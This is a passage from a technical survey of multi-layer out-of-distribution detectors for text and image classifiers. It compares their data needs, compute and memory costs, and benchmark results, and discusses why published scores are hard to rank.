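| Mahalanobis distance with logistic regression | Real outliers or adversarial pseudo-outliers | Blocks, perturbation sizes to try | Learned weights can offset them | None | A gradient and an extra pass per block |
| Gram detector | Training and held-out ID data | Layers, orders of the matrix | Ignored | None | 32 times the classification time |
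| TRUSTED | None | Power mean, number of directions | Features averaged before scoring | None | One depth calculation |
| Prototype Fusion | None | Layers, weights | Ignored | None | One stored vector per class and layer |
| Isolation forest on score vectors | Training ID data, preferably held out | Base score, number of trees | Partly captured by successive splits | None | 1 ms per input |
| Mahalanobis distance on score vectors | Training ID data, preferably held out | Base score | Captured by the covariance | None | 6 ms per input |
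| Functional-data detector | Training ID data | Base score | Ignored | None | One weighted sum |
| MaSF | Training and held-out ID data | Tests for channels and layers | Corrected in the threshold, not the ranking | Average false-alarm rate | 0.93 times the classification time |
| Ordered p-values | Held-out ID data, about 24,000 examples for 12 layers | Scores to combine, $\varepsilon$ | Any dependence allowed | False-alarm rate of the finished detector, with high probability | All base scores, then sorting |
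| JTLA, joint test | Held-out ID data | Number of neighbours | Learned from ID score vectors | None beyond a threshold set on ID data | Neighbour search at every layer |
| LA-OOD | Training ID data, pseudo-outliers from its edge | Layers | Ignored | None | One SVM per layer |
| EOOD | Training ID data, jigsaw images | Number of neighbours | Only one block used | None | Entropy estimate for every image |
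| Entropy rule for CLIP | Unlabelled ID data | Maximum number of layers, bins, temperature | Affect the spread of the average | None | 50 seconds once, then an average |
| Voyager | ID data, about 5,000 web images as outliers | Outliers, layers, network size | Left to the router | None | Two minutes of training, then 0.1 ms per image |

A missing guarantee needn't rule a detector out, because recalibrating its final score on held-out ID data gives it the same guarantee as MaSF.

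### Time and memory

In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin and colleagues measured how much time each aggregation rule adds for a single input:

| Rule | Added time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.03 |
| Median | 0.06 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.14 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.50 |
| IRW depth | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 1.14 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5.82 |

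Mahalanobis distance is oddly the slowest, given that it uses only a twelve-by-twelve matrix for twelve layer scores. The order may depend more on the software than on the methods. It's also unclear whether the times cover one class or all of them. If they cover one, a banking classifier with 77 intents would need about 88 ms for the isolation forests and 450 ms for Mahalanobis distance, unless it ran the classes in parallel.

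Computing the base scores can take far more computation than combining them. With a separate covariance for each class, the bank's detector computes 924 Mahalanobis distances per message, each using a 768-by-768 matrix. This takes about 545 million multiplications, roughly a third of what BERT needs for a 20-token message. With one pooled covariance per layer, the engineer can transform the embedding once per layer and then measure ordinary distances to the class means, which takes about 8 million multiplications.

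Memory use follows the same pattern. Darrin and colleagues consider it the main overhead, since applying Mahalanobis distance at every layer requires one covariance matrix per layer instead of a single one. At four bytes per number, each matrix takes 2.4 MB, so twelve take 28 MB. But their formula uses a separate matrix for every class in each layer, which raises the total to 2.2 GB for 77 intents. Maximum cosine similarity needs the embeddings of all training examples at every layer, or about 370 MB for 10,000 messages. Prototype Fusion stores one average vector per class and layer, which would take less than 3 MB.

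The image timings in the first table, given relative to classification time, come from Haroush and colleagues. They also criticise nearest-neighbour detectors such as JTLA, which must compare each new input with the whole training set at every layer.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues measured how extracting features from all of CLIP's layers, instead of only the last, affects memory use and speed. For ViT-B/16, it raised memory use by 10% on average but reduced the time per image by 6%. The reduction is probably noise, although they suggest that the hardware works more efficiently with the extra features. In batches of eight, the last-layer runs took 67 ms per image with a standard deviation of 20 ms, and the all-layer runs took 55 ms. A whole batch took between 0.43 and 0.54 seconds whether it contained one image or eight, so most of the measured time was fixed overhead, which could have hidden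 the time added by the extra layers.

### Why published scores can't be ranked

Even the highest softmax probability, which has no layers to combine and nothing to fit, gets very different results in different papers. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, Lee and colleagues found that it rejected 32.5% of SVHN images. Haroush and colleagues used the same pre-trained networks and report 27.8%. Gul and colleagues used a smaller ResNet-18 and report about 81%. The choice of network therefore changed the result by around 50 percentage points, far more than the gap between most of the detectors in this comparison.

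The base score matters too. Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested several base scores on the same CLIP models and outliers. The table shows the average percentage of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ImageNet images.

| Base score | ViT-B/32, last layer | ViT-B/32, several layers | ViT-B/16, last layer | ViT-B/16, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 45.61 | 29.01 | 42.27 | 30.70 |
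| Largest logit | 68.39 | 68.06 | 67.72 | 59.12 |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 69.14 | 66.66 | 77.24 | 61.21 |
| Energy | 98.07 | 97.72 | 98.72 | 98.09 |

With ViT-B/32, combining several layers improved detection by almost 17 points when the base score was the softmax probability, but by only 0.3 points when it was the largest logit. With the largest logit, AUROC fell from 83.21% to 82.31%. Someone who tested only one of these scores could have concluded either that combining layers helps a lot or that it barely helps.

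FPR95 figures are also hard to compare because papers differ on which class is positive. The isolation forest's 21% on MILTOOD-C is the share of ID messages it wrongly flags, whereas the entropy rule's 30.70% is the share of outliers it misses.

Even averages within one table may cover different datasets. Gul and colleagues list five outlier datasets in their CIFAR-10 comparison. The five AUROCs for the highest softmax probability on DenseNet average 91.53%, but the printed average is 91.86%, which matches the result of including SVHN from another table. The printed average for LaREx, 92.64%, covers only the five datasets, and including SVHN would raise it to 93.53%.

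### Detectors tested under one protocol

Comparisons are more reliable when one team runs several detectors on the same classifiers and outliers. Haroush and colleagues did this for MaSF, the Gram detector, the Mahalanobis detector and ResFlow, which replaces the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussian assumption with a learned density. They fitted the Mahalanobis detector and ResFlow on adversarial images. The table shows the percentage of outliers caught at a 5% false-alarm rate over 18 combinations of classifier, ID data and outliers.

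| Detector | Average | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis detector | 86.2 | 41.9 |
| ResFlow | 89.6 | 48.9 |
| Gram detector | 94.9 | 80.4 |
| MaSF | 96.4 | 83.7 |

The two detectors that use only ID data are better on average and much more consistent. This doesn't show that their aggregation rules are better, because their base scores also differ. When Haroush and colleagues kept Mahalanobis distance and replaced the regression with p-values and Fisher's method, the average rose by less than three points.

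Good results on one classifier may not carry over to another. Gul and colleagues tested detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. ESOOD, which picks a layer for each image, had the second-highest average AUROC of twelve detectors on ResNet-18 but the lowest on DenseNet. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, ESOOD wrongly accepted 18% of texture images on ResNet-18 and 97% on DenseNet.

OpenOOD, a benchmark with standard datasets and evaluation, could make such comparisons easier. Meza De la Jara and colleagues followed its protocol for outliers that resemble ImageNet photographs, using the NINCO and SSB-Hard datasets. Their entropy rule had an average AUROC of 75.71%, compared with 68.12% for the last layer alone and 73.62% for SeTAR with fine-tuning, the best of the other CLIP methods. But the comparison doesn't include MaSF, the Gram detector or Prototype Fusion.

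### Why text and image results disagree

Darrin and colleagues found large average gains from combining layers in text classifiers but not in image classifiers. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on CIFAR and measured detection at each layer. The last layer was usually the best and always performed very well, so they concluded that aggregation was "somewhat irrelevant" for this model.

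They describe the result as consistent with earlier image research, citing Lee and colleagues and Wang and colleagues as finding no significant improvement from aggregation. The earlier results are more favourable to aggregation than this suggests. Weighting all blocks clearly improved Lee and colleagues' ResNet detector on SVHN, although they needed outliers to set the weights, and Wang and colleagues' LA-OOD slightly outperformed its best single layer on mixed outliers.

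Combining layers can still help when the last layer is the strongest. In tests by Meza De la Jara and colleagues, the last layer was the best single layer of CLIP's ViT-B/16 too, yet averaging it with weaker layers improved detection. Darrin and colleagues plot the layers of their vision transformer separately, which doesn't rule out a similar gain from combining them.

Architecture alone can't explain the disagreement. The text encoders in MILTOOD-C are transformers, and so is the vision transformer that showed no gain. CLIP's ViT-B/16 has a similar design to that vision transformer, yet it benefits. There is some evidence of a difference between convolutional networks and transformers trained on labelled images, since the functional-data detector of Dadalto and colleagues led on all the convolutional networks but not on the transformer.

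**The training objective** has more direct support. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that averaging layers helped CLIP's caption-trained ViT-B models but hardly changed the results for a supervised vision transformer. The comparison isn't perfect, because the supervised model's base score came from its own classification step and CLIP's came from class names. Caption training also doesn't guarantee a gain, since CLIP's larger ViT-L/14 hardly benefited.

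Training on labels does not always prevent a gain from combining layers, since Darrin and colleagues found one with text encoders that were also fine-tuned on labels. Those encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, were first trained to predict masked words, which may have left more varied information in their layers. The closest image model in the CLIP study is MAE, which was trained to reconstruct masked parts of images, and averaging its layers helped moderately. A better test would be to fine-tune image encoders with different pre-training on the same labels and use the same base score for all of them.

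**How similar the outliers are to the training data** matters for supervised image classifiers. Gul and colleagues tested each detector on similar photographs (CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the reverse) and on less similar images of house numbers (SVHN). The table gives AUROC in percent for the highest softmax probability (MSP) and two detectors that use several layers.

| Classifier and ID data | Similar photographs: MSP | ESOOD | Prototype Fusion | House numbers: MSP | ESOOD | Prototype Fusion |
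|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88.76 | 84.56 | 87.94 | 93.60 | 98.19 | 98.94 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.62 | 79.78 | 74.47 | 72.92 | 90.19 | 95.52 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 86.78 | 86.56 | 88.34 | 93.46 | 97.89 | 98.74 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 75.72 | 73.45 | 67.57 | 79.82 | 94.56 | 96.33 |

Both multi-layer detectors beat MSP on house numbers with every classifier, but on similar photographs each beat it in only one of four comparisons. The base scores differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the extra layers, but the Gram detector and MaSF show the same pattern.

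One possible reason is that different layers encode different concepts. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that, in CLIP's ViT-B/16, concepts such as colours and textures were most prominent in layers 2 to 5, and objects and activities in layers 9 to 12. If supervised classifiers are similar, their early layers can detect a house number as an outlier by its texture, but add mostly noise when the outlier is another photograph of an animal or a vehicle.

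CLIP is an exception to the pattern. The entropy rule raised its AUROC by 7.6 points on the similar outliers in NINCO and SSB-Hard, but only by 2.7 points on the more distant ones, where the last layer already reached 90.83%.

This suggests the strength of the last-layer detector may explain much of the disagreement. Meza De la Jara and colleagues also added intermediate layers to NegLabel and CSP, two stronger CLIP detectors that compare images with extra words as well as the class names. The table shows the average FPR95 in percent for ViT-B/16, using the same outliers throughout.

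| Detector | Last layer | With intermediate layers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over class names | 42.27 | 30.70 | 11.57 |
| NegLabel | 25.40 | 23.79 | 1.61 |
| CSP | 17.51 | 15.52 | 1.99 |

The text results look similar. On MILTOOD-C, the isolation forest improved greatly on IRW depth, which did badly at the last layer, but the other two base scores left little room for improvement. The same would be true of the CIFAR transformer if its last layer already detected outliers very well. The text and image results may therefore differ less than the overall averages suggest.

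### How outlier-free the detectors are

A detector can run without outliers even if its developers used outliers to design it. If they tried several versions on the test outliers and kept the best, the reported result probably overstates how well the detector works on other kinds of outliers. The next table lists what the developers compared using OOD results and what they disclose about those comparisons.

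| Detector | Compared on OOD results | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Gram detector | Sums with and without division by the ID average | Results for both |
| Prototype Fusion | Last features against three stages, four weightings, amount of ID data | Graphs for all three, but no rule for choosing layers in another network |
| Anomaly detectors on score vectors | Three base scores with five second-stage detectors | Results for every pairing, but the method's description leaves the numbers of trees and neighbours open |
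| Functional-data detector | Base scores for the transformer, alternative anomaly detectors | Results for the alternatives |
| MaSF | Eight combinations of tests and channel summaries | Results for all eight |
| Entropy rule for CLIP | Seven ways of selecting layers, number of layers, bins, temperature | Graphs for all of them |
| Voyager | Number of layers, network size and other settings | Acknowledges that the chosen settings were the best on the test outliers |

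Most of the papers disclose these comparisons but still describe their methods as free of OOD data. That description is accurate for the finished detectors, except Voyager, which trains on outliers. Some design choices avoid tuning on OOD results. Haroush and colleagues use the outputs of all convolutional and dense layers in MaSF, so it has no layer set to tune. TRUSTED takes a plain average, and LA-OOD uses pseudo-outliers.

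The bias depends on how many versions the developers tried and how much the results vary by chance. Suppose 15 versions are equally good and their measured averages have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 15 will then appear about 1.7 points better than it is. Darrin and colleagues tested 15 pairings of base score and second-stage detector and recommend cosine similarity followed by IRW depth because it had the highest average on MILTOOD-C. Chance alone is unlikely to explain its five-point lead over the isolation forest, but an engineer shouldn't expect the full lead on new data.

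The entropy rule works about equally well with a wide range of bin counts, so tuning the bin count could not have helped much. The choice of layers is harder to transfer between datasets. When Meza De la Jara and colleagues used the test outliers to find the 50 best layer subsets for ImageNet and the 50 best for Pascal-VOC, only four subsets were on both lists.

Those four shared subsets had an average FPR95 of 30.0% over the two ID datasets, compared with 28.8% when the entropy rule chose layers separately for each dataset. A fixed subset can therefore come close to the rule, but finding these subsets required outliers from both benchmarks.

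Developers could measure this bias by choosing all settings on some outlier datasets and reporting results only on others. Raghuram and colleagues did something similar with outlier classes when they tested the supervised Mahalanobis detector.
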